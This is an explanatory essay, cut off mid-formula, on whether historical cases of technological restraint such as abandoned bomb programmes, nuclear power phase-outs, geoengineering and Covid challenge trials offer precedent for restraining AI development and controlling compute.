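# Do past cases of technological restraint apply to AI, a general-purpose technology that spreads as software?

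## What are the restraint precedents, and why is AI said to be different?

Technological restraint means deciding to delay, limit or give up developing or deploying a technology that someone had reason to pursue. For example, governments have cancelled nuclear weapons programmes, and regulators have blocked some medical trials. People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite such precedents as evidence that restraint is possible again. Their critics mostly accept the history but dispute that it applies to AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, which means it has uses across most of the economy, like electricity or the computer, and it spreads as software.

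People cite past cases of technological restraint to rebut the belief that technology advances whatever anyone decides. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025), Garrison Lovely quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the New York Times in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." Altman was knowingly paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Lovely also reports that people inside AI companies usually give a milder version of the argument, that human-level AI is too useful to leave unbuilt and that if one company abstains, a less responsible one will go ahead.

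### The collections of cases

Much of the recent discussion goes back to Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Grace was responding to people who feared AI but habitually dismissed any slowdown as futile or extreme. The essay lists about ten fields where Grace guesses that worries about safety or ethics have kept research or uptake far below what it could be. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together in the laboratory) organised a moratorium on their own work, then set lasting guidelines that ruled out some experiments.

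Grace also includes a case in which nobody was holding a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. The entries are uneven, as Grace acknowledges. In the one on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, Grace remarks that maybe these just aren't useful.

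AI Impacts also keeps a list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, with a stricter test for its main category. Through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect the actor, so a company that drops a product for fear of its own losses doesn't count. By October 2023, AI Impacts had investigated three cases.

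| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone, as AI Impacts estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate) | Global organisations, large countries | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine) | Drug companies and ethics review boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

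Each estimate spans a factor of ten, so it gives only an order of magnitude. AI Impacts notes that it has not looked into about a dozen other entries, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled the largest collection of precedents, which he introduced in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the site Verfassungsblog. In an online comment, Maas put the working list at about 160 candidate cases, many still in need of analysis. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early form of internet. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan, banned firearms for 250 years.

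Some of Maas's cases are not restraint in the strict sense. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, seemingly because nobody saw the opportunity, not because anyone decided against it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The list therefore overcounts restraint. Maas argues that it also undercounts, because people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while weapons that nobody built get little attention, and people who do come across them tend to assume that they would never have worked. Both points seem right, so the count of 160 cannot show how often tempting technologies are restrained. Estimating that rate would also require counting the ones that went ahead, using the same criteria.

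### What a precedent can prove

People draw two conclusions from these lists, and the two need very different amounts of support.

One use of restraint precedents is to refute the claim that people will build every technology that is feasible and valuable. A single feasible and valuable technology that people chose not to build, such as a strep vaccine, is enough to refute it, even if that technology is nothing like AI. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), a forum post against inevitability, aptly calls such cases "existence proofs". The post concedes that the historical analogies are imperfect but still concludes that inevitability is a choice, not a physical law. The concession doesn't weaken this conclusion, which never relied on an analogy.

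Skeptics can still object that the technology in any given case was worthless or unworkable, so it matters how carefully someone has investigated the case. They can also claim that people build every useful technology *eventually*. The strep A ban doesn't refute that claim, because it ended after about three decades. Grace considers it a bad mental habit to fall back on this claim, because it treats a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. Whether thirty years is a long delay depends on what the time is needed for.

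The other conclusion is that the precedents make restraint of AI more likely than one would otherwise have thought. This is an argument by analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes as citing accepted similarities between two systems to support the existence of a further one. How strong that support is depends on whether AI shares the features that brought about the earlier restraint. If someone gives AI restraint a one per cent chance because, as far as they know, nobody has ever held back anything valuable, hearing about the strep vaccine should change their mind. It should not if their reason is that software is so easy to copy.

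Past restraint by single actors seems to have been helped by long development paths with an uncertain payoff and no profit along the way, by one institution owning the work, and by public aversion. Maas judges all of these absent or weaker in AI, and says that AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. Maas, who compiled the longest list of precedents, therefore claims only that it gives reason to be less pessimistic and does not offer it as a blueprint.

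*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses everyday regulation to argue that technology can be held back. The United States tightly controls new drugs, housing and nuclear power, and every state licenses hair stylists. (The supplement calls much of this regulation excessive and says the drug regulator causes more deaths than it prevents.) One objection is that nuclear power frightens people because of the bomb, whereas AI makes them think of ChatGPT. The supplement accepts this, but replies that the obstacle is then a failure to understand the danger, not an inability to restrain technology. That is a fair answer to the difference in public feeling, but it doesn't address differences in the technology itself.

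Competition is another reason to doubt that the precedents apply to AI, since a country or company that abstains may lose to one that doesn't. Grace replies with a simple game in which two rivals each decide whether to build. Each builder uses up one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses ten units; otherwise, a lone builder takes ten from the other side. If the rival builds, building is better because it brings an expected loss of six, compared with ten for abstaining. If the rival abstains, abstaining is better because it loses nothing, while building loses one on average. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, and mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it. If the chance of catastrophe is low enough, the game becomes an ordinary arms race, in which building is always better. Grace says the numbers are made up,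 but the game shows that rivalry alone doesn't determine whether building is the better choice, which also depends on how dangerous the players believe the technology to be.

### How developers make a model, and how states make bomb material

The critics base their case on physical and economic differences, mostly between AI and nuclear technology, so it helps to know roughly how both work.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network processes huge amounts of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training uses the most computing and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage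 refines the model with narrower data and feedback on its answers, which takes less computing but more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People in the field call both computing power and the chips that supply it "compute".

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model. Running it, called inference, takes far less hardware than training. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. The weights of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The gap between training and inference has narrowed somewhat because newer "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps, which takes more compute for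 each question.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access over the internet, or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model with private weights.

A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Plants now usually do this by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in fast cylinders called centrifuges, as the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes. The heavier molecules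 move outward, and the plant draws off the lighter ones. One centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade.

Nearly all commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium enriched above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched. Charles Ferguson, a nonproliferation specialist, writes in *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs* that weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched above 90 per cent, and that a first-generation weapon takes about 25 kilograms of it, compared with more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

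Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade is done by the time it is fit for a power station, even though it is then only about 4 per cent uranium-235. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapon grade. Counting atoms shows roughly why. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 825 of the others to reach 4 per cent, another 140 to reach 20 per cent, and only 27 more to reach 90 per cent, which is weapon grade.

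An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapon-grade uranium. Ferguson explains that an operator could feed reactor-grade uranium back through the centrifuges and reach weapon grade in four or five passes, or could reconnect the centrifuges, which takes days or weeks in some designs. Plutonium is a second route to a weapon. Reactors produce it from uranium-238 as they run, and a reprocessing plant can chemically separate it from the spent fuel.

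### Four alleged differences and one reply

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz make most of the case against the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that restraining AI would mean giving up much more, because AI has applications in every sector, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is the bomb and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that AI's strategic value rises by degrees. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old one changes its position in the world, but an AI system's value depends on how well it performs, so there is no obvious point at which to stop improving it.

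AI is also easier to copy. People can duplicate technical knowledge and trained models without limit, while a nuclear bomb needs scarce material that its owners can refuse to sell. Kahn and Horowitz use the term "excludability" for how well owners can keep others from obtaining a resource, and they think AI has no input as excludable as enriched uranium or plutonium.

The remaining difference concerns dual use, meaning that one technology serves both peaceful and harmful, especially military, ends. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nuclear technology is dual-use but has clear lines between peaceful and military uses that AI lacks, because enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. This overstates how clear the nuclear lines are. The US Department of Energy reports that highly enriched uranium also powers naval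 vessels and some research reactors, and Ferguson notes that reprocessed plutonium can go back into reactor fuel. Ferguson even calls a plant that enriches uranium for reactors a latent factory for bomb material. Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology can still be separated, but inspectors have to keep checking that plants don't cross from one to the other.

All four differences come from comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Grace's and Maas's lists also include many technologies that are nothing like them, and any of the four may be smaller or absent when AI is compared with those technologies.

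The general reply from advocates of restraint is that controlling hardware can make up for the difficulty of controlling software. Training a leading model requires an enormous number of advanced chips, and Barnett observes that a few factories make virtually all of them, with equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers. That would make compute a chokepoint, an essential input that a few actors can withhold, as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. Barnett considers an international regime in which states prohibit training runs above a set size, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. The rules apply to training because policing every small cluster able to run a dangerous model would be far harder.

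Kahn and Horowitz had already argued that controls on compute are inadequate. They cite large-scale smuggling of chips to China, expect Chinese firms to catch up in manufacturing, and add that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Barnett agrees with them that chip production is concentrated today and that this advantage may not last. Kahn and Horowitz conclude that controls can only delay competitors for a limited period. Barnett draws the opposite practical lesson, that governments should act while they still can.

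### Copying a policy and learning from one

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a systematic review of 43 works, that real differences between AI and nuclear technology would not make the nuclear precedent useless. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, in which Hatz includes the Cold War rivalry around it. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

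The review distinguishes between copying a nuclear policy and drawing lessons from nuclear history, which critics of the analogy tend to conflate. Copying a policy, such as by founding an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, requires AI to resemble nuclear technology in whatever made the policy work. Drawing lessons requires much less similarity. Researchers use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to identify exactly how the rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. They also study failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to give an international body control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected. One study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and warns that rivals will see any AI agreement that locks in one country's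 lead the same way. Ambitious proposals are also easier to discuss now because statesmen once debated such a radical plan.

If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for AI, the reason it would fail can be a useful lesson. The reviewed studies repeatedly find that inspectors would struggle to monitor software that changes quickly and leaves little physical trace. Several focus on chips instead for that reason, applying the idea of controlling a necessary input without assuming that the IAEA's methods would also transfer.

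Hatz shows convincingly that researchers use the analogy in these ways. We can't judge from the sample how good the resulting lessons are, because the inclusion rules favour authors who had already found something in nuclear history to recommend. Hatz also reports a more basic difficulty that some of those authors raise, which is that there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it to find out which decisions made the difference.

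## What made past technologies possible to hold back?

Dozens of governments had to decide whether to build a nuclear bomb, and because some did and others did not, we can compare their choices. Governments also dropped nuclear-powered aircraft and breeder reactors, and some gave up nuclear power altogether. AI Impacts has looked closely at two other cases, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials for covid vaccines. How much any of these six cases shows about restraint depends on how strongly people wanted the technology, since giving up something few people wanted proves little.

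### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), Bleek found that about 31 countries had at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. About two thirds of the countries that explored the idea (21 of 31) never got a weapon, but only seven of the 17 that launched a programme stopped short. Not all of those seven chose to stop. Iraq's programme ended with its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. Maas's observation that states abandoned most of their programmes therefore holds only if it includes the ones they merely considered.

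Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb for years before giving it up, as *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes. The armed forces asked for a study within weeks of Hiroshima. From 1949 a state-controlled company planned civilian reactors that could also supply weapons-grade plutonium, while defence researchers designed a programme to produce 100 battlefield weapons. The commander-in-chief and the Conservative Party wanted the bomb, as did the prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first. His Social Democrats were split, with the party's women's federation most firmly opposed, so he postponed the decision, first to 1958 and then to the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, research into protection against nuclear attack served as cover for work on weapons design.

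Support for a Swedish bomb fell during the delay. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes favoured a bomb and 36 per cent opposed it; by 1965, 17 per cent favoured it and 69 per cent opposed it. The other armed services feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared that a bomb programme would threaten its new fighter. The United States sold Sweden missiles and cheap enriched uranium, on condition that the uranium did not go into weapons. The uranium made ordinary power reactors cheaper to run than the type suited to bomb-making. Swedish officers also came to believe that the Americans would defend Sweden. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it has not reversed that decision. Jonter finds it hard to imagine this outcome without Erlander's handling of the issue.

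*Nuclear U-Turns*, by Hersman and Peters, finds that American pressure also weighed heavily on South Korea and Taiwan, which reversed their programmes despite dangerous neighbours. The treaty by itself did less. An article on the history site Bunk compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, because several states with active programmes stayed outside it and others kept adding to their nuclear capabilities without building a weapon. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which compares several national decisions, concludes that norms and domestic politics matter but that security concerns shape both. A government that feels secure is therefore freer to respond to a peace movement.

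Stopping early was also much easier than disarming. *Sovereignty and trading states* counts only four countries that gave up nuclear weapons they already had, and three of them (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) had inherited the weapons from the Soviet Union. Only South Africa dismantled bombs it had built itself. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in 1993 that there had been six (Council on Foreign Relations, *South Africa: Why Countries Acquire and Abandon Nuclear Bombs*).

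### Nuclear aircraft and breeder reactors

From 1946 to 1961 the US military tried to develop a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. The crew needed heavy shielding, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material. President Kennedy cancelled the programme after it had cost about $1 billion without producing an aircraft that flew on nuclear power. By then long-range missiles and ordinary bombers could do the job. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas attributes the end of nuclear aircraft to risk concerns and costs, though the cost alone might have been enough to end the programme.

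A breeder reactor produces more fissile material than it uses, so it could make a country's uranium last far longer, but only with reprocessing to recover the plutonium. US nuclear officials and reactor makers wanted both technologies because they expected uranium to run short. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor, and the US government began to worry about companies trading plutonium as fuel. President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977 and tried to cancel a demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee.

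President Reagan lifted the reprocessing ban in 1981, but Congress stopped funding the Clinch River breeder reactor two years later, after its estimated cost had multiplied, and no American company ran a commercial reprocessing plant for the next four decades. Uranium had turned out to be plentiful, which weakened the economic case for reprocessing. Fear of proliferation held the technology back for about four years, and poor economics did so for much longer, although investors may also have feared that another president would bring back the ban.

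### Nuclear power

Unlike those two projects, nuclear power already worked and earned money when countries began to restrict it. Local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s. Later opponents built national organisations but, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), never defeated nuclear power in national politics. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, kept tightening its rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The United States has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

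AI Impacts could not establish whether anyone intended this result, so the American case fits the definition of restraint only loosely. Officials required more safety but may never have decided to do without new reactors.

The estimate of what the United States lost depends heavily on what nuclear power would have replaced. AI Impacts assumes that under different regulation nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. Shifting a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution and $30 billion of climate damage each year. If nuclear replaced gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and the deaths prevented would fall to about 2,000, though the climate benefit would still be about $20 billion.

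Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power more deliberately. Italian voters turned against it in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided that year to phase out its reactors and closed the last in 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting half of Germany's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, plus 1,100 early deaths, while reduced accident risk and waste were worth $0.2 billion.

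France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so restraint on nuclear power held only in some countries. But accidents had effects across borders. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before (CNAS, 2025). The restraint may now be weakening, because technology companies want electricity for AI. *New Nuclear Responsibility*, by Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, describes a potential revival but notes that delays and cost overruns stopped earlier ones.

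In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts doubts that anyone was as tempted by these technologies as their total benefits suggest. Korzekwa argues that much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, would have been better public health, which no utility can charge for.

### Solar geoengineering

The same doubt about who could capture the value is much larger for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most commonly with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit in the trillions, but no single actor would receive all of that benefit. A large country would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total. A coastal city could build flood defences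 for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain only marginally. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation.

Timing also weakens the geoengineering case. Geoengineering would take effect within months or years, and the damage from global warming is not yet very high, so Korzekwa finds it unsurprising that nobody has deployed it. Some people dispute that there is any benefit. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, published in Breakthrough Journal, argues against even research, partly because climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies.

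The lack of *research* on geoengineering is harder to explain by a lack of demand. Until 2006 scientists observed a taboo on the subject and published one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked. AI Impacts knew of two attempts between 2010 and March 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so public funders rarely pay for such work, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Large countries seem unwilling to use geoengineering without experiments that measure the risks, while opponents object to the experiments partly because nobody has shown that they are safe. A small number of people can hold back a technology this way for a long time if nobody powerful needs it soon.

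### Covid challenge trials

A challenge trial can be quicker than an ordinary vaccine trial because researchers infect volunteers deliberately instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two colleagues proposed using one in place of phase three of covid vaccine testing, the final stage, which involves tens of thousands of people. AI Impacts puts the cost of doing without challenge trials in the trillions of dollars and blames the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research. Reviewers are held responsible if they approve a trial and a volunteer dies, but not if people die because a vaccine came late.

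In the history given in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022), ethics played a smaller part in holding back these trials. A challenge trial needs a specially manufactured strain of the virus and a preliminary study to find the right dose, which experts estimated would take from a few months to more than a year. Pfizer and Moderna began their phase three trials in July 2020 and had results by November because the virus was spreading so fast. The US government had also spent heavily to manufacture vaccines in advance. Johnson & Johnson, which was running late, paid for a challenge strain in case infections became too rare for an ordinary trial. Infections remained common enough, and its vaccine was authorised before the strain was ready.

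Faster evidence that the vaccines worked might not have brought them to patients sooner. *Pandemic clinical trials* notes that the US drug regulator also required two months of safety data on half the participants. But a study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that challenge trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The upper figure is exactly eight times the lower, so the estimate seems to assume a fixed loss for each month of delay. It therefore depends almost entirely on how soon a challenge trial could have started.

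Caution probably caused some delay. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health, the main US medical research agency, were sceptical of challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, from the spring of 2020. Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute, called them a "Plan C or D". But the restraint did not last. British researchers, with £33.6 million of government money, infected their first volunteers in March 2021. They had calculated that someone who only just met their entry criteria had a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of the value of an earlier vaccine, because demand was not changing that quickly.

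### The features that helped

Maas's list of features that make restraint easier fits the military projects best. Nuclear aircraft took a long time to develop, brought in no sales during development and depended on one government. Bomb programmes are similar, though Sweden's shared reactors with a civilian industry. Nuclear power is the exception. It had customers and many owners, and engineers knew it worked, yet public aversion and the regulation that followed stopped it in several countries. Of the six cases, it is the most encouraging for anyone hoping to restrain AI, which also has customers and many owners.

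In all six cases, the people who held back also had a tolerable substitute, a feature Maas doesn't list. Sweden expected American protection, and the US Air Force had other bombers. Countries without new reactors burned coal and gas. Vaccine makers could run ordinary trials. This fits the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's finding that states resist banning a weapon that is their only means of achieving some goal (summarised in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, 2022).

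Most of these were decisions that one government or company could make alone. When rivals have to hold back together, the requirements are stricter. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, divide them into desirability and feasibility. Arms control is desirable to a state if a weapon seems horrible or destabilising enough to outweigh its military value. It is feasible if states can agree on a clear line, keep to it and check on each other, and if only a few of them need to agree. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons, which are more horrible, because they are so much more useful.

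States sometimes ban weapons that are useful. The CNAS report notes that gas still has military value because even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, vision and aim. States keep to such agreements mostly because they fear the other side will respond in kind, but an accident can end this restraint. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

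The table combines these features with the substitutes and applies them to AI. The entries are rough, especially for public aversion.

| Feature | Bomb programmes | Nuclear aircraft | US breeders and reprocessing | Nuclear power | Geoengineering | Covid challenge trials | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long development, uncertain payoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Less so |
| No income along the way | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No: OpenAI alone takes in about $50 billion a year |
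| One owner | Yes, in each state | Yes | Largely | No | No | No | No |
| Public aversion | Grew over time | Minor | Some | Strong | Strong among activists and many scientists | Sponsors feared it | Some support for limits |
| Tolerable substitute | Allied protection | Missiles, ordinary bombers | Plentiful uranium | Coal, gas | Emission cuts, flood defences | Ordinary trials | None obvious |
| Others can see a breach | With inspections | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard for software |
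| Who had to hold back | Each state separately | One government | One government | Each country separately | Every large country | A few sponsors | Perhaps every capable developer |
| Did it hold? | Mostly | Yes | Yes | In some countries | Yes, up to 2023 | Until March 2021 | |

AI differs most from the precedents in the income it already brings in. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and more than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI still runs at a loss, but customers pay for each intermediate version, whereas an unfinished nuclear bomb had no customers. Korzekwa expected in 2023 that companies would find it easier to capture the value of AI than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the revenue since then supports this.

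Outside pressure would also be harder to apply. South Korea and Taiwan gave way to a far stronger ally they depended on for security. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, and no country has that kind of leverage over the US government. Restraint there would have to come from domestic politics, as it largely did in Sweden.

Korzekwa is more hopeful about social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing among doctors and might not survive, and Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations as equally villainous. But the taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was tiny, whereas many researchers have already staked their careers on AI. People also need to be able to tell when someone has broken a norm. They would soon notice someone building a nuclear plant, but a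 data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

### Were the technologies worth having?

Some of the six technologies may have been bad investments, in which case dropping them was ordinary good sense. Maas replies that people too readily assume an unbuilt technology would never have worked, but that is hard to test without building it. Looking at what happened where nobody held back provides a partial test.

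Nuclear power clearly passes this test, since France gets most of its electricity from it. Nuclear weapons also pass, since ten countries have built them. Nuclear aircraft do poorly, because the Soviet Union also worked on them and gave up. Commercial breeder reactors do poorly too, because France connected a full-size one, Superphénix, to its grid in 1986 and closed it in the late 1990s. Commercial reprocessing does better, since France has kept it going. The British challenge trial showed that such trials were possible, but not that one could have been ready in time to matter. The test can't be applied to geoengineering, because no country has deployed it.

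When a technology fails because it is too expensive, that doesn't always count against Maas's argument, since restraint can itself raise costs. Korzekwa points out that nuclear plants got cheaper with experience until about 1970, like most new technologies. Regulation and opposition then reduced the number of plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high. Someone looking only at today's prices would conclude that nuclear power was never competitive. This defence is weaker for nuclear aircraft and breeder reactors, which governments funded generously for years before anyone stopped them.

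Maas's list includes an example from AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Machines of roughly that kind now exist, so the idea was workable, though perhaps not with the computers of the time. The example supports Maas's warning about hindsight, because ending the programme had looked like a sensible response to an idea that did not work. But it is poor evidence for lasting restraint, since others built the machines later.

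If we remove nuclear aircraft and breeder reactors from the six cases and discount challenge trials, nuclear power and the bomb programmes are still good evidence that people can forgo something valuable. Geoengineering may also become good evidence if it remains unused once the damage from warming is much greater.

We know that nuclear power and nuclear weapons were worth having because some countries went ahead with them. If every country had refused, a sceptic could argue that the technology was no good anyway. Unfortunately for advocates of restraint, the precedents that best answer this objection are therefore ones in which only some countries held back.

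Partial restraint of past technologies still greatly reduced their risks. Korzekwa observes that these risks mostly grew with the amount that people built, so someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power plants are about twice as bad as one. Italy's decision against nuclear power reduced the risk even though France decided in favour of it. Likewise, each state that gave up its bomb programme left one fewer government able to start a nuclear war. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, Korzekwa argues, norms and regulation that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still be inadequate.

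Geoengineering is the closest match to AI on this point, because one large country could change the climate for everyone. No country has done so, but each would probably gain only around $10 billion a year, with most of the benefit decades away, while an AI company can earn several times that now. If the danger from AI instead grows with the number of systems in use, or comes only from a few very large ones, holding back some developers would reduce it, and the record of nuclear power would be more reassuring.

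## Does being general-purpose and dual-use rule out restraint?

Many critics think AI's thousands of uses are enough to set it apart from past cases of restraint. A country that gives up nuclear power loses one source of electricity, but these critics think holding back AI would mean giving up too much. They also think nobody can ban its dangerous uses while leaving the rest alone.

### The case that AI is too general

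Kahn and Horowitz, in their AI Frontiers article, object to treating AI as a weapon. They expect its most common uses to be commercial, or military uses that don't involve weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions. AI might make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more people with physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. Kahn and Horowitz would rather copy the bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

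Restricting only dangerous AI systems requires telling them apart from the others. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), a Bulletin article, overstates how clear the lines are in nuclear technology but is more convincing about AI. It argues that no special "mode" separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. A system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could write disinformation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, claiming that it is structurally impossible to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI because they are the same technology in different settings.

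Arms control usually works by counting weapons and capping their number. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, consider it a category error to apply this method to AI. On a single day the same model might help a lawyer, a phishing gang and a protein designer, and an inspector would see no change in anyone's inventory. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the paper, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose.)

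Yet Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and other inputs, so they think a general-purpose technology can be controlled. They reject control by agreement because they expect China to cheat.

The objection claims that restraint would give up too many benefits and that compliance would be too hard to check. The first claim is right for a ban on all AI, but a ban on one part of AI would give up only the benefits of that part. The second claim is harder to answer. If rival states agreed to give up only the dangerous part, each would need to know that the others had done so. Political scientists have studied when that is possible.

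### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals could save money by agreeing to stop an arms race, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks that a military base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, which Coe and Vaynman consider incomplete because a state can prove its good faith by allowing inspections.

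Coe and Vaynman build a model in which one state may try to arm secretly while the other watches. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the watched state keeps to a deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

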